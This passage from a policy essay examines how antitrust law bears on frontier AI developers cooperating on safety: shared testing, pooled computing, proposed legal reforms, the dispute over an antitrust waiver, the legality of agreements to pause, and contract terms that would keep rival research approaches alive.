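Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, lists seven forms of collaboration. Developers could test each other's models, share accident reports, exchange safety methods, pool computing, build models together for use in tests, write common standards, or agree to pause development. He thinks that joint testing, accident reports and joint model building are unlikely to raise serious legal problems. A company's lawyers may still advise against them, because even a case the company wins is slow and expensive.

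Pooled computing is the form that deals most directly with a shortage of cash. Felstead argues that it would support smaller developers and prevent companies from cutting safety work when they are short of resources. This works only if members commit their chips for a fixed period, so they can't move them to customers when demand jumps. But that commitment may deter developers that are short of cash from joining.

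He proposes four reforms:

| Reform | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Amend the joint research Act | Allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review |
| Copy the exemption for sharing information on cyber threats | Let developers exchange information and help on frontier risks |
| Issue new guidelines on collaboration | Tell developers which safety projects the agencies would accept |
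| Encourage "business reviews" | Let developers ask the Department of Justice about a specific plan in advance |

The last two need no new law, but they don't stop private lawsuits, and the agencies can change their positions. Developers can already ask for a business review, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suspects they fear getting no clear answer and drawing attention to themselves. Felstead also reports that by June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and that several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work.

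None of the four reforms requires developers to keep pursuing different approaches. An exemption that lowered the risk of sharing could make it easier for them to merge two teams that were trying different things. Congress could limit this by refusing the exemption to any agreement that restricts a member's other research, as the 1984 Act already does.

### The dispute over a waiver

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three developers had been discussing a standards body before 12 September 2026, when Amodei publicly called for cooperation on testing and auditing. Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver, a promise not to enforce competition law against safety talks. On 15 September, Claims Journal reported Lehane's view that the companies didn't need one.

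Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill with a narrow legal exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Congress had added it to an annual defence bill by mid-September, according to a person familiar with the matter, but any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. The bill is close to Felstead's second reform, but it is about sharing information, so it wouldn't clearly cover a joint safety budget or laboratory.

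On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The lawsuit is about the pace of development, so it is little guide to whether joint safety research is legal. Still, it shows that customers will sue even when the government has no apparent interest in suing.

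Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because the need for a waiver depends on what the companies want to discuss. The companies probably don't need one to compare test methods. If they discussed how long each would hold back its next model, a waiver would matter a great deal, and the one Amodei asked for might not be broad enough.

### Agreements to slow down

An agreement to slow development limits what companies offer their customers, whereas joint safety research need not. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as per se illegal. Even under the rule of reason, developers might not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it made people safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who said they had banned competitive bidding because it led to dangerous work.

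Felstead explains that the risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. He uses four versions from a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| How developers come to pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low |
| They sign a contract with each other | High |
| Each signs with the same auditor, whose findings can pause them all | Lower than a direct contract, but still serious |
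| A law requires it | None under competition law |

The Standards Authority could end up in the third row, because Hassabis suggested that it might coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. If the companies put that power in the same contract as their joint tests, a lawsuit over the slowdown could involve the tests too. Separate agreements would let the testing continue if a court struck down the one covering the slowdown.

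Safety research could also lead companies to slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

In the simplest version, the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and safety advances at 60% of their top speed. If they stay level with safety, profits grow by 6%, which is four percentage points less, so both prefer this to racing if the chance of disaster from racing is above 4% a year. If better research raises the speed of safety to 80%, they give up only two points, and the threshold falls to 2%.

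Each firm must still expect the other to hold back, and over a middle range of risk, either racing or restraint is a possible outcome in the model. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer, because one can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Common tests could help by showing each firm how far the others have got. But release dates and product plans are the kind of information competition authorities least want rivals to exchange. An independent tester could publish results for AI models without passing on any plans.

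### Terms that would protect the range of approaches

The most important term that the laws and proposals suggest for a pool's contract is that members stay free to run rival projects, even in the same field while the joint work is under way. American law gives partners a reason to include this term, while European law requires it only for unrelated fields and after the project ends. A member with no money left can't use this freedom, which is one more reason to reserve part of the joint budget for projects chosen by a minority of members.

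Open membership would answer part of Gomez's complaint and bring in developers with different ideas. It would need fees that a small company can afford, such as a percentage of revenue, and votes that don't depend on how much each member pays. The pool could still refuse members that wouldn't keep dangerous information secure.

Publishing results lets outsiders check the work and try other approaches, but a test loses much of its value if developers can see the questions in advance. If the body replaces its tests every quarter, it can keep the current set secret and publish most of the old ones, along with every model's answers. It would have to hold back questions that contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious.

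Felstead wanted time limits for pauses, and they would suit joint research as well. Without an end date, a member that no longer believes in approach A has to persuade the others to close a project that already has staff and a budget. If the contract ends after two years, the supporters of A have to make the case for continuing, and the others can move their money to B. A safety test, however, should stay in force until the body has a replacement, because the danger it measures may still exist when the contract ends.
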